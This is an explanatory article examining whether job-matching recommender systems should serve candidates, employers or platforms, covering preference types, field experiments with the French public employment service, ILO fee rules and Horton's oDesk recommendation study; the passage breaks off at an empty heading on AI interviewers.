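# Whose preferences a job-matching system should optimise

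## How job platforms decide who sees whom

Software now does much of the work of matching people who want jobs with organisations that have vacancies. Job boards such as Indeed, professional networks such as LinkedIn and many public employment services use it to choose which vacancies candidates see and which candidates employers see. A candidate may want the best-paid job within reach of home. An employer, or a recruiter acting for it, wants the strongest person who will accept, and other employers often want that same person. No system can give everybody their first choice, so its designers have to favour some wishes over others. They often do this without discussing it, when they pick the number that the software should maximise.

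Much therefore depends on the system's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, as an estate agent acts for the seller of a house. A platform (the job board, employment service or software vendor that runs the matching system) could act for candidates, for employers, for both, or for itself. Its objective is the quantity its designers build it to maximise, such as clicks, applications or hires, and is usually the best clue to who the principal is. Most platforms pursue the objective through a recommender, a system that scores options and shows each user the highest-scoring ones. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, describe a routine shared by otherwise widely varying designs: the recommender scores each pairing of a candidate with a vacancy, sorts the vacancies by score, and displays the top few.

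### From exposure to hire

The process starts with exposure, which means how often, and how prominently, a platform shows a vacancy or a candidate to the other side. The platform controls this step. Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, models what follows as a chain of chances. The candidate receives a ranked list of vacancies, reads some of them, chiefly those near the top, and decides whether to apply. The employer then receives a list of its applicants, which the software has sorted by how well each suits that employer, reads some of those, and decides whom to accept. For any one candidate and vacancy, then:

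chance of a match = chance that the candidate reads the vacancy × chance of applying after reading it × chance that the employer reads the application × chance of accepting after reading it

Researchers often assume that the chance of a user reading an entry is one divided by its position, so a user always reads the first entry and reads the fifth 20% of the time. Suppose a candidate would apply with probability 0.3 after reading a vacancy, and the employer would accept with probability 0.3 after reading the application. If the vacancy is first on the candidate's list and the candidate is first on the employer's, the chance of a match is 1 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.3, or 9%. If the vacancy is fifth and the candidate third, the chance is 1/5 × 0.3 × 1/3 × 0.3, or 0.6%, which is fifteen times lower even though neither party's preferences have changed.

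The candidate's place on the employer's list also depends on who else applied, and that depends on which jobs the platform showed to other job seekers. So the platform has some influence over the employer's decision even when a human recruiter makes it.

Actual hiring has more steps than the model. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) divides it into sourcing, screening, selection and evaluation. In sourcing, the employer writes an advertisement, the platform distributes it and the candidate decides whether to apply. In screening, the employer narrows the pool, which averages more than 100 candidates per posting, and may use software to do so. Some tools are simple questionnaires that filter out, for example, anyone without a driving licence. Others score how a candidate plays a computer game, or the facial expressions, wording and tone in a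 recorded interview. The employer decides whether to use such a tool, but the vendor who built it has probably decided much of what counts as a good answer. In selection, recruiters and managers hold interviews, and the employer makes an offer, which the candidate can still decline. Employers sometimes use a program to estimate how likely the candidate is to accept a given salary.

How a manager evaluates current staff can affect which candidates the software later puts forward. If an employer dismisses people early, their short tenure enters the data, and tenure is one of the outcomes that sourcing and screening models learn to predict.

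### How a job differs from a film or a product

Most research on recommender systems concerns shops and streaming services. A million people can watch the same film on the same evening, and a shop can restock a popular kettle, but a vacancy usually goes to one person. A viewer can also choose a film without anyone else's agreement, whereas an employer can refuse any applicant, and a candidate recommended to an employer can ignore any message that follows.

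Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, studied what happens when a platform overlooks this. Their data come from a Japanese dating service, whose process they describe as close to that of many job platforms. The service scored each possible pair by multiplying four predictions: that the user receiving the list would log in, that this user would like the other person, that the other person would log in too, and that the other person would return the like. It then showed each user the people with the highest scores. Each list made sense on its own, but together the lists sent many users to the same few people. This crowding is usually called congestion. On a job platform, it means too many candidates pursuing the same few vacancies, or too many employers pursuing the same few candidates. Bied and colleagues deliberately leave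 congestion out of their model and rank vacancies for each candidate separately, a simplification to remember when reading their results.

It also matters who the recommendations are for. *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* (2023), a survey of technical and legal research, distinguishes job recommenders, where the candidate is the user and vacancies are the items, from candidate recommenders, where the vacancy is the user and candidates are the items. The same person can be a user in one part of a platform and an item in another.

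### Three meanings of "preferences"

To serve somebody's preferences a system needs some record of them, and the word covers at least three different things.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) defines stated preferences as those that emerge when people are asked directly. On a job platform, these are the occupation, hours and lowest acceptable wage that a candidate enters at registration. People may report them inaccurately, and the wording of a question can sway the answer. Someone also has to decide how much each answer counts. The French public employment service matches candidates to vacancies on such criteria, and Bied and colleagues rebuilt a simplified version of its system with the service's own weights. Occupation and skills make up two thirds of the score and the lowest acceptable wage less than 7%, so a candidate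 who cares mainly about pay can say so on the form and still get results that barely reflect it.

Revealed preferences are preferences inferred from choices, such as clicks, saves and applications. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024), a paper about online public debate, points out that people choose only among the options they notice. On a job platform, the platform has picked most of those options. If it has only ever shown a nurse hospital jobs, the nurse's choices reveal nothing about their interest in school jobs. An application also carries less information than it seems to. In the model that Bied and colleagues use, it shows that applying looked worth the trouble, but not how much better off the job would make the person or how likely the employer was to say yes.

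What would make people better off is a third thing. The 2024 paper describes considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. These are closer to welfare, although a well-informed person can still choose a job that turns out badly. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that designers routinely confuse these preferences with behaviour. They write that a recommender "predicts clicks but hopes to identify preferences", and people can click mindlessly. Server logs don't record considered preferences, so a platform that wants to serve them has to estimate them, using assumptions that others may dispute.

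The choice between these signals greatly changes the list. When Bied and colleagues ranked vacancies in French data using a model of who gets hired where, the vacancy that best met a candidate's stated criteria came 4,403rd on average.

Employers have the same three kinds of preference: the requirements they advertise, the people they shortlist, and the people who would do the job well. Their choices can reflect prejudice as well as judgement. Fabris and colleagues cite experiments in which employers contacted Black applicants less often than otherwise identical white ones. A system that learns from such choices will learn the prejudice too.

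### The platform's own interest

Commercial platforms also have to earn money, and Indeed earns it from employers, who can buy some of the visibility on the site regardless of which jobs candidates would prefer to see first. Indeed tells employers that free postings lose visibility as new ones arrive and, on its *Special Offer* page, that they disappear from view after 30 days. It says that paid postings, called Sponsored Jobs, are the first jobs people see, and on its *Sponsored Jobs* page it offers to "prioritize your role over similar job posts in search results".

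The way employers pay matters too. Indeed charges them per click and per started application. According to Recruit Holdings' *FY2025 Q4 Results*, a presentation by Indeed's Japanese parent company, this comes to less than 1% of salary, against 20–25% at agencies that recruit for direct hire. Indeed earns the same price for a click whether or not it leads to a job. Employers who never hire anyone will presumably stop paying, so the company has a reason to care about good matches, but its revenue depends on them only loosely. HR Tech Feed's *Recruit Holdings Annual Results for Indeed* reports that US revenue per job posting rose 17% in the financial year 2025 despite stagnant demand for hiring. Recruit's chief executive, Hisayuki Idekoba, describes Indeed in Recruit Holdings' results as a "Two-sided Decision-making Marketplace" that improves matching for both job seekers and corporate clients,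 and expects margins above 50%. A public employment service has no such pressure to earn revenue, and Bied and colleagues can assume that the French one simply aims at candidates' welfare.

### What existing systems predict

Bied and colleagues also listed what a number of known systems predict. The table includes most of their list, with the year of each system's paper. It adds two newer LinkedIn systems, described in *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) and *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026).

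| System | Year | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry in a contest on data from Xing, a professional network | 2017 | Impressions and clicks |
| CareerBuilder | 2021 | Applications |
| Indeed | 2022 | Clicks and applications |
| LinkedIn | 2022 | Applications and saves |
| Swedish public employment service | 2022 | Clicks |
| Danish public employment service | 2022 | Hires, by occupation |
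| French public employment service | 2024 | Hires, by firm |
| Dutch public employment service | 2025 | Hires, by occupation |
| LinkedIn, job matching | 2025 | Applications |
| LinkedIn, job search | 2026 | Relevance, clicks, applications, shortlisting, dismissals and bad fits |

The older rows may no longer describe what the companies run, as LinkedIn's three entries suggest. The commercial systems all predict clicks or applications, and only those from public services predict hires. The data available to each probably explain much of this difference. Liu and colleagues prefer applications to clicks because people weigh their qualifications, experience and career plans before applying, while a click may signal only passing interest. But applications at LinkedIn are 16 times rarer than clicks or skips. Hires must be rarer still, and a job board may never find out about them. The French service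 has caseworkers who record hires, though even its records can miss those that happen elsewhere.

The prediction target also determines whose decisions the system learns from. Candidates decide whether to apply, so a model that predicts applications learns their revealed preferences but does not account for whether an employer would accept the candidate. A hire requires both sides to agree, so a model that predicts hires also learns employers' habits.

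When a system has several targets, someone has to decide how much each one counts. For the 2026 job search, Borisyuk and colleagues tested training weights of 0.4 each for clicks and applications, 0.1 for dismissals, and 0.05 each for shortlisting and a signal they label "badfit". Compared with equal weights, these made the model slightly better at predicting clicks and applications and slightly worse at predicting dismissals and bad fits. A separate model grades how relevant each vacancy is to a search, following LinkedIn's product policy, so the ranking reflects the company's own idea of relevance as well as users' behaviour. The new system cut the rate of poor matches among the top ten results by 47%, and LinkedIn's search overhaul as a whole raised daily active users by more than 1.2%. The increase in users is good for LinkedIn, but it is harder to tell whether it is good for candidates,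 since a person who has found a job has less reason to come back.

### A market of three candidates and three employers

The conflict is easier to see in an invented market where Ana, Ben and Chloe are looking for work and employers X, Y and Z have one job each. The first table shows how much each candidate values each job, out of 10.

| | Job X | Job Y | Job Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 4 |
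| Ben | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Chloe | 10 | 4 | 3 |

The next shows how much each employer values each candidate.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Employer Y | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Employer Z | 10 | 4 | 1 |

A candidate without a job gets 0, and so does an employer whose job stays empty. There are six ways to fill all three jobs:

1. Ana–X, Ben–Y, Chloe–Z
2. Ana–X, Ben–Z, Chloe–Y
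3. Ana–Y, Ben–X, Chloe–Z
4. Ana–Y, Ben–Z, Chloe–X
5. Ana–Z, Ben–X, Chloe–Y
6. Ana–Z, Ben–Y, Chloe–X

In assignment 1, for instance, Ana gets 10, Ben 6 and Chloe 3, while X gets 10, Y gets 5 and Z gets 1.

Suppose the platform shows each candidate only the vacancy they value most. All three see X and apply there. X hires Ana. Ben and Chloe get no job, and Y and Z receive no applications. If the platform instead shows each employer only its favourite candidate, X, Y and Z all approach Ana. She accepts X, and the other two jobs stay empty. Either way, the only hire is Ana at X. Real lists are longer and people try again after a rejection, so an actual market would do better, but applications and offers would still tend to concentrate on X and Ana.

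Each of the six assignments fills three jobs instead of one, but they differ a good deal in who gains. There are five main views on how to choose between them. On the job-seeker view, the system should act for the candidate and rank vacancies by what that candidate can expect to gain. On the employer view, it should act for the organisation with the vacancy and find the person who will do the job best. A third view is that the system should favour neither side and make as many matches as possible across the whole market, which Tomita describes as the typical main objective of a platform. Those who put fairness first want the platform to spread opportunities on both sides, so that nobody ends up with almost nothing. On the stability view, the system should produce a matching in which no candidate and employer would both prefer each other to what they got.

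## The case for serving the job seeker

The main argument for serving the job seeker is that candidates usually have more to lose than employers. A large employer that settles for its second choice gets a slightly weaker team, and it can spread such losses over many posts. A candidate usually has one job at a time, which takes up much of the week, and a candidate who finds no job may have little to live on. Among the French job seekers whom Bied and colleagues invited to an experiment in 2022, the average person had been out of work for more than 15 months, and about half were not eligible for unemployment benefit. The contrast is weaker for a café with three staff, where one bad hire can do serious damage. The argument therefore supports favouring the candidate by default, with room for exceptions.

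### Public services and the ban on charging workers

Public employment services reflect this view, since governments run them mainly to help people into work. A 1948 convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, commits governments to maintain a free public employment service. It has 92 ratifications, according to slides from WAPES (2024), the world association of public employment services. These services also need employers to post vacancies, so they can't neglect employers altogether, but governments fund the services for the sake of unemployed candidates.

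International rules on private agencies also tend to favour the job seeker. Under one part of the ILO's *C96 Fee Charging Employment Agencies Convention Revised 1949* (1949), governments undertook to abolish for-profit agencies that charge fees and, until then, to supervise them and approve their charges. The ILO's *Private Employment Agencies Convention, C181, 1997* (1997) accepts private agencies but forbids them to charge workers "directly or indirectly, in whole or in part, any fees or costs". It counts job seekers as workers, and its definition of an agency includes any private service that matches job offers with applications, which seems to cover commercial job platforms.

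The ban guards against a well-known abuse. Recruitment fees are often substantial, and *What are recruitment fees?*, a guide from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, says they sometimes take the form of loans at high compound interest. SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, attributes much of the push for regulation to groups trying to prevent debt bondage and human trafficking.

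A government may exempt certain categories of workers and specified types of service from the ban, provided that it acts in the workers' interest, consults employers' and workers' organisations first and reports its reasons to the ILO. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 40 under *Convention concerning private employment agencies*, including France and Japan but not the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, China or India. Some countries that have not ratified it may have similar rules in national law.

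A newer treaty, the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), contains no such ban. The agencies' own trade body, the World Employment Confederation, had wanted one, according to its article *ILO reaches compromise on digital platform work* (2026). The treaty does entitle platform workers to a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their access to work, although its definition of a platform fits ride-hailing apps more obviously than job boards. It too binds a country only after ratification, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026).

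These rules show that governments have long seen the candidate as the party who needs protection, but don't require platforms to act on the candidate's behalf. If anything, the ban on charging candidates pushes commercial platforms towards employers, their remaining source of income, so the case for serving candidates is strongest for a public service.

### What a vacancy is worth to a candidate

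A platform that acts for candidates still needs a number to maximise. Bied and colleagues derive one from a model in which an unemployed person comes across vacancies one at a time and decides whether to apply to each. It uses these symbols:

- U is the utility that the job would give this type of candidate per unit of time, judging by what the platform can observe, such as pay, hours and distance.
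- ε (epsilon) is the candidate's personal liking or dislike for the job. The candidate knows it and the platform does not. It averages zero, and σ (sigma) measures how widely it varies.
- p is the chance that the employer says yes if the candidate applies. The candidate knows this too.
- V0 is the value of staying unemployed and continuing to search, and r is the rate at which the candidate discounts the future. Multiplied together, rV0 is the value of continued search per unit of time.
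- k is the cost of applying and R is the psychological cost of a rejection. Both are scaled (multiplied by r plus the rate at which jobs end) to put them in the same units as U.

A candidate who applies has a chance p of exchanging continued search for the job, a gain of U + ε − rV0. With chance 1 − p, the employer says no and the candidate bears R. The application costs k either way. Applying is worthwhile if

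p(U + ε − rV0) − (1 − p)R − k > 0

Dividing by p and rearranging gives the lowest utility at which an application makes sense, which economists call the reservation utility:

U* = rV0 − R + (k + R)/p

The last term raises the threshold more when the candidate is less likely to get the job. If k + R is 0.1, it adds 0.2 when the chance is one in two and 2 when the chance is one in twenty.

The surplus is the amount by which the job's utility clears this threshold:

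Δ = U − U*

The candidate applies whenever Δ + ε is above zero. Bied and colleagues assume that ε follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution, which makes the chance of applying 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). When Δ is zero, the candidate has a 50% chance of applying.

The platform can't see ε, so it has to average over the values that ε might take. Where Δ + ε is positive, the candidate applies and gains p(Δ + ε) on average, with the costs of applying and of possible rejection already deducted. Where it is negative, the candidate moves on and gains nothing. The average over all these cases is the vacancy's value, or expected surplus:

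Γ = pσ log(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

Here log is the natural logarithm. To serve the candidate, the platform sorts vacancies by Γ (gamma) and shows those with the highest values. This list is the best one for the candidate because, if a list included one vacancy and left out another with a higher Γ, swapping them would make the candidate better off.

The platform can use this rule without measuring utility directly. With σ set to 1, Γ also equals p × −log(1 − chance of applying), so the platform only needs to predict how likely a job seeker is to apply and how likely the application is to succeed. However, it has to rely on the model's assumptions about why people apply.

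### The inversion problem

Suppose σ is 1, rV0 − R is 0 and k + R is 0.1, and compare three invented vacancies. A is an attractive job that the candidate is unlikely to get. B is a decent job that the candidate has a fair chance of getting. C is easy to get, but most people in the candidate's position would rather keep looking than take it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, U | 3 | 1 | −2 |
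| Chance of success, p | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reservation utility, U* | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Surplus, Δ | 1 | 0.5 | −2.2 |
| Chance of applying | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Chance of applying and getting the job | 0.037 | 0.12 | 0.050 |
| Expected surplus, Γ | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.053 |

Ranking by utility puts A first, as does ranking by predicted applications, which many commercial systems use. But B is worth about three times as much to the candidate as A. Ranking by the chance of success puts C first, although it is the least valuable of the three. Ranking by predicted hires, meaning the chance that the candidate applies and gets the job, correctly puts B first but places C above A.

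Kleinberg and colleagues call this mismatch between predicting behaviour and serving the person the inversion problem. Unlike their mindless clickers, the candidate in this example makes no mistakes. The problem arises here because A and B are both worth applying for, and a system that learns only from applications can't infer how much they differ in value.

Similarly, Besbes (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, found that recommenders in general can significantly reduce their users' utility by optimising for engagement. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), Anwar and Hardt showed formally that a recommender can exploit temptation by steering users towards options that engage them but leave them less satisfied. Temptation probably matters less on a job platform than on a video site, because an application takes more effort than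 a click.

The invented candidate also applies far more readily than real ones. When applications are rare, Γ is close to the chance of a hire multiplied by one plus half the chance of applying. At an application rate of 1%, that multiplier is 1.005, so a system that predicts hires accurately would rank vacancies almost perfectly. How much the inversion problem harms candidates is therefore an empirical question.

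### Two lists for the same person

To answer it, Bied and colleagues worked with the French public employment service and began with two systems. The first was a simplified version of the service's own matching on stated criteria, which they treat as a signal of U, and the second was a neural network that estimates hiring chances, their signal of p. They used 66,914 hires from 2019 to train the network to score the job each person got above jobs they did not get, then tested it on people who found work later that year. The network's top 100 recommendations included the job the person took in 57.5% of cases, compared with about 5% for matching on stated criteria.

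The two systems usually rank vacancies very differently. Across 18,873 vacancies in transport and logistics, the best match on stated criteria ranked 4,403rd on average by hiring score, and the vacancy with the best hiring score ranked 2,027th on average by stated preferences. Extreme cases inflate these averages, but the medians are still 3,093rd and 381st. For the median candidate, the top vacancy on the hiring list offered a 6% chance of success, compared with 2% for the top vacancy on the stated-preference list.

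In the first experiment, in March 2022, the service emailed 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 took part. Each received ten vacancies from one of five randomly assigned algorithms: the stated-preference list, the hiring list, or one of three mixtures. For each mixture, the researchers shortlisted vacancies that did well on at least one score, kept the top quarter, half or three quarters by hiring score, and reordered those by stated preferences. Because there was no untreated control group, the experiment can show which list people responded to best, but not whether any list beats searching without recommendations.

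Participants rated their first two vacancies out of 10. The stated-preference list, which best matched what people had told the service they wanted, received the lowest average rating, 4.17. The mixture that kept the top half scored 4.41, and people clicked on its vacancies about 15% more often. But its lead over the pure hiring list was within the margin of error, so the result is stronger evidence against using stated preferences alone than for mixing. Applications were too rare to distinguish the algorithms with much confidence, and only three recommendations led to a hire.

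The service chose the weights, and they may be wrong, so it would be hasty to conclude that people don't know what they want. When Bied and colleagues estimated weights from the applications of transport and logistics workers, a good fit on location or occupation had the largest effect, and pay mattered slightly more than skills. The service gives skills five times the weight of pay. Its live system also excludes some vacancies, and in a trial alongside the second experiment it left 15.4% of job seekers with no recommendations.

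### The redesigned algorithms

In the second experiment, in June 2023, the researchers tested four new algorithms alongside the two original systems. They built three of the new ones with the formula in mind. One predicted applications. Another, Vadore.2, approximated ranking by Γ using a hiring model with predicted applications and the fit with each stated criterion as extra inputs. The third mixed Vadore.2 with stated preferences. The fourth was a hiring model that used a different machine-learning method, to check whether the method rather than the objective explained the results. The service emailed 150,000 people, of whom 30,973 took part. There was again no untreated control group.

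The table shows how much each algorithm differed from the stated-preference list in average rating and in the percentage of recommendations that people clicked on or applied to. The last column gives an estimate of expected surplus as a share of the highest attainable surplus.

| Algorithm | Rating out of 10 | Clicks, percentage points | Applications, percentage points | Share of attainable surplus |
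|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | 0 (average 4.94) | 0 | 0 | 24% |
| Original hiring model | +0.30 | +0.75 | +0.09 | 63% |
| Hiring model, other method | +0.40 | +1.00 | +0.22 | 61% |
| Vadore.2 mixed with stated preferences | +0.58 | +1.14 | +0.22 | 73% |
| Predicted applications | +0.80 | +1.28 | +0.38 | 83% |
| Vadore.2 | +0.64 | +1.17 | +0.29 | 91% |

People applied to vacancies from Vadore.2 and from the application model about twice as often as to those from the stated-preference list. All the differences in the table's three middle columns are statistically significant except the original hiring model's effect on applications.

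The experiments also tested the model's account of behaviour. Because the researchers assigned algorithms at random, they could see how people responded to vacancies with different preference scores and hiring chances without candidates' own search habits distorting the results. Across almost 50,000 participants, higher preference scores and higher hiring chances both made applications more likely. The researchers estimate that a fall in the hiring chance from 6% to 2% deters candidates as much as a drop in the preference score of between half and four fifths of its range. This is good evidence that p belongs in the formula, and it suggests that candidates have some idea of their chances, as the model requires.

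For the last column, Bied and colleagues used the algorithms' scores to estimate how likely each vacancy was to attract an application and how likely an application was to succeed. They combined the two into Γ. Their benchmark was the average Γ of the ten available vacancies with the highest Γ for each person, and Vadore.2 reached 91% of it. Ranking by predicted applications would lose about 17% of what candidates could have gained, so the inversion problem is present but modest in this setting. The researchers warn that the loss could be much larger where recommendations more strongly influence whether people apply.

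The benchmark somewhat favours Vadore.2. When the researchers estimated which applications succeed, Vadore.2's score was the only one that helped to a statistically significant degree, so a list sorted largely by that score was likely to do well. Actual hires don't confirm the ranking either. By the welfare estimates, Vadore.2 should have produced about 0.9 more hires per 10,000 recommendations than the stated-preference list. The measured difference was practically zero, with a margin of error of about 1.1 either way, which is compatible with both the predicted gain and no gain. Bied and colleagues say that a proper test on hires would need samples several orders of magnitude larger. The evidence that candidates like these recommendations and act on them is much stronger than the evidence that they end up in better jobs.

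The formula also treats candidates as short-sighted, meaning they don't become choosier when the recommendations improve. In an appendix, the researchers show that any list that would help short-sighted candidates also helps those who raise their standards, though by less.

### Ana, Ben and Chloe

In the six-party example, the candidates' values for assignments 1 to 6 add up to 19, 15, 22, 20, 18 and 20. Candidates as a group therefore do best under assignment 3, where Ana takes Y (9), Ben takes X (10) and Chloe takes Z (3).

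An adviser who worked only for Ana would not recommend the assignment that totals 22, because Ana prefers X and X would hire her. If the platform served each candidate separately and judged everyone's chances correctly, it would send Ana to X. Ben would have no chance at X and would do best at Y, which would leave Z for Chloe. This is assignment 1, which totals 19. To reach 22, the platform has to steer Ana away from X, so that she loses 1 and Ben gains 4.

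"Serving the job seeker" can thus mean doing the best for each candidate individually or doing the most for all of them together, and these aims can conflict even when employers' wishes are ignored. Bied and colleagues' formula corresponds to the first aim. A public service might reasonably prefer the second, but it would have to justify to Ana its decision to hide the job she wanted most.

### What the formula leaves out

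Employers enter the formula only through p. They can refuse a candidate, but the formula doesn't include how much they would benefit from a hire. An employer that would be delighted with someone counts the same as one that would barely accept them, as long as both are equally likely to say yes. Bied and colleagues deliberately set aside firms' outcomes and wider social objectives, and name systems that also benefit firms as an important extension.

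That is a fair description of their project, but it leaves out the work created for employers. On the paper's estimates, fewer than 2% of applications to the vacancies that Vadore.2 recommended would succeed, so employers would handle more than 50 applications for every hire. The formula counts the candidate's effort in applying but not the employer's effort in reading applications. Employers who tire of unsuitable applicants can stop posting vacancies, so even a platform devoted to candidates has some reason to take that effort into account.

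Competition between candidates is a more serious difficulty, because it affects the people the formula is supposed to help. The formula takes p as given for each person, but p depends on who else applies. Suppose the platform recommends vacancy B to so many people that each one's chance falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The reservation utility rises from 0.5 to 1, and the vacancy's value, Γ, drops by almost two thirds, from 0.195 to 0.069. Vacancy B is then barely better than vacancy A, whose Γ is 0.066, so recommending B first to everyone is close to a mistake, even though it would be right for a single candidate.

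Bied and colleagues deliberately left congestion out of the model. They answer that a platform could correct the lists afterwards, for example with optimal transport, a mathematical method that can spread candidates across vacancies. They did not do so in these experiments, where crowding was probably slight because only about 31,000 people took part in the larger one, in a region where some 600,000 were looking for work in a typical week of 2019. If the service sent such lists to everyone, popular vacancies would attract more applicants, and some candidates would take jobs that others would otherwise have got.

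## The case for serving the employer

The employers who receive the applications also have a claim on the system. An employer usually pays for it, decides what the job involves, and bears the consequences if the new person can't do the work or leaves within weeks. It is also legally responsible for how it chooses. On this view, the platform should act for the employer, much as a recruitment agency does, and find the person who will do the job best.

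Payment is the weakest of these reasons. An employer that buys a service can fairly expect the seller to work for it. But where governments forbid agencies to charge workers, candidates can't buy the same loyalty, so the fact that employers pay is weak evidence that their interests matter more.

The cost of a bad hire is a stronger reason to serve the employer, especially in jobs that people leave quickly. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) cites estimates that up to 60% of US call-centre workers leave each year, so firms have to keep recruiting and training replacements.

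Legal responsibility is probably the best reason to serve the employer. If a rejected applicant sues, the employer has to defend the decision, so it has good reason to want control over the software that shaped it. Blaming the software may not help. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

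Serving the employer may also benefit candidates. Employers sometimes leave a job open because finding and assessing people takes too much effort. Software that reduces this effort could lead to hires that would not otherwise happen.

### Search, scores and past applicants

Many hiring products already serve the employer. In recruiter search, a common kind, a recruiter enters requirements and receives a ranked list of people. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes how Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, does this with a commercial platform called TalentClue. An employer submits a vacancy, and an analyst at the agency turns it into keywords and filters, which can cover education, experience, location, age and gender. TalentClue returns matching profiles, the analyst shortlists candidates, and the employer interviews them. Although Barcelona Activa is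 a public service for job seekers, each search starts from an employer's request.

Designers sometimes judge talent searches by what recruiters click on. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, lists one that raised click-through conversion by 17% in an online test lasting nine working days. Recruiters evidently found the results more worth pursuing, but click-through doesn't measure whether they hired better people.

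A second kind of product scores how well a résumé fits a vacancy. Workday, an American human resources software company, offers one called Candidate Skills Match. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the tool extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and gives the employer a grade such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The grade reflects the employer's stated preferences, so if the posting asks for a skill that the job doesn't need, a capable applicant without it may get a lower grade.

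A third kind, such as Workday's Fetch, shows recruiters people who have applied to the employer before. This saves the employer a new search and can give someone who narrowly missed one job a chance at another, if they are still looking.

How much these products influence employers depends on the stage of hiring. Barach, Kaul and colleagues (2019), in *Small Numbers Bargaining in the Age of Big Data*, studied an online labour platform by comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation. Firms relied heavily on the recommendations when deciding which applicants to view, but ignored them when choosing whom to hire from those they had interviewed. Experienced employers relied on them less, as did firms hiring for specialised jobs. The software therefore mainly affects who gets considered, which matters a great deal to applicants who are overlooked.

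### What a shortlist is worth to an employer

The economist John Horton set out the employer's side of the problem in *Computer-Mediated Matchmaking* (2012). The model uses these symbols:

- v is the value to the employer of filling the vacancy.
- c is the cost of assessing one applicant.
- q₁, q₂ and so on are the applicants' chances of proving suitable, starting with the most promising.
- a is the number of applicants the employer assesses.

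The employer fills the job if at least one of those it assesses proves suitable, which has the probability

h(a) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₐ)

The employer's expected gain is v × h(a) − c × a. If it also actively recruits people, it pays a fixed cost that good recommendations should reduce.

Suppose that filling a job is worth 100, assessing an applicant costs 6, and three people apply, whose chances of filling it are 20%, 10% and 5%. The employer does best by assessing only the first two. It then has a 28% chance of filling the job and an expected gain of 28 − 12, or 16. Assessing the third person would cost 6 and add only 3.6.

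Now the platform recommends somebody with a 30% chance. The employer does best to assess this person and the 20% applicant, which raises the chance of filling the job to 44% and the expected gain to 32. But the employer no longer assesses the 10% applicant, because doing so would now add only 5.6. Economists call this crowding out. In other cases a good recommendation leads an employer to assess more people in total, so experiments are needed to find out whether other applicants lose.

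This calculation has the opposite gap to the one in Bied and colleagues' formula. It includes the employer's effort but not the applicant's, and it scores a candidate who would love the job the same as one who would put up with it.

### Recommending freelancers to employers

Horton tested recommendations in 2011 on oDesk, then the largest online labour market, where employers hired people for remote work such as programming, design and data entry. The experiment covered 11,414 vacancies from employers who were new to the site. For about half of these, chosen at random, a window appeared as soon as the employer posted the job, showing about six freelancers the employer could invite to apply. The algorithm picked people whose listed skills matched the vacancy, who had good test scores, ratings and past earnings, and who seemed to be available. Employers in the control group didn't see the window,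 but employers in both groups could still search the site and invite people themselves.

The table shows the percentage of vacancies with each outcome in the 2012 draft.

| Outcome | With recommendations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All vacancies: employer hired someone | 23.0% | 22.5% |
| Technical vacancies: employer hired someone | 24.6% | 21.1% |
| Technical vacancies: employer hired an uninvited applicant | 21.9% | 19.5% |
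| Technical vacancies: employer hired someone it had invited within an hour of posting | 4.8% | 3.7% |

Recommendations made no significant difference overall to the share of vacancies filled. For technical jobs, mostly programming, they raised that share by about a sixth according to the draft, and by 20% according to the published version, *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* (Horton, 2017). For other jobs, the share was slightly lower with recommendations, which the draft treats as no effect.

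A result that appears in only one subgroup can be a fluke, but Horton reports that this one remains significant after a standard correction for testing two groups. The correction is more reassuring if technical jobs were an obvious group to examine from the start than if Horton noticed the difference afterwards. Technical vacancies attracted fewer applicants and, on Horton's estimates, cost more to screen, which could plausibly explain the difference. In the published paper, Horton also found that recommendations worked best for jobs likely to attract few applicants.

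The recommendations did not hurt other applicants to the technical jobs. Employers who saw recommendations were more likely to hire people who had applied without an invitation, and Horton's explanation is that these employers examined all their applicants more thoroughly. The extra hires probably didn't replace jobs elsewhere either. In a survey, only 15% of oDesk's employers said they would have hired someone locally for their latest project if the site had not been available. Their usual alternatives were to do the work themselves or leave it undone.

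The experiment is good evidence that a tool built for employers can also help candidates, at least where suitable people are scarce. But it was limited to remote freelance work, and it compared people competing for the same vacancies, so it can't show what happened to the other jobs that the recommended freelancers might have taken.

### An AI interviewer

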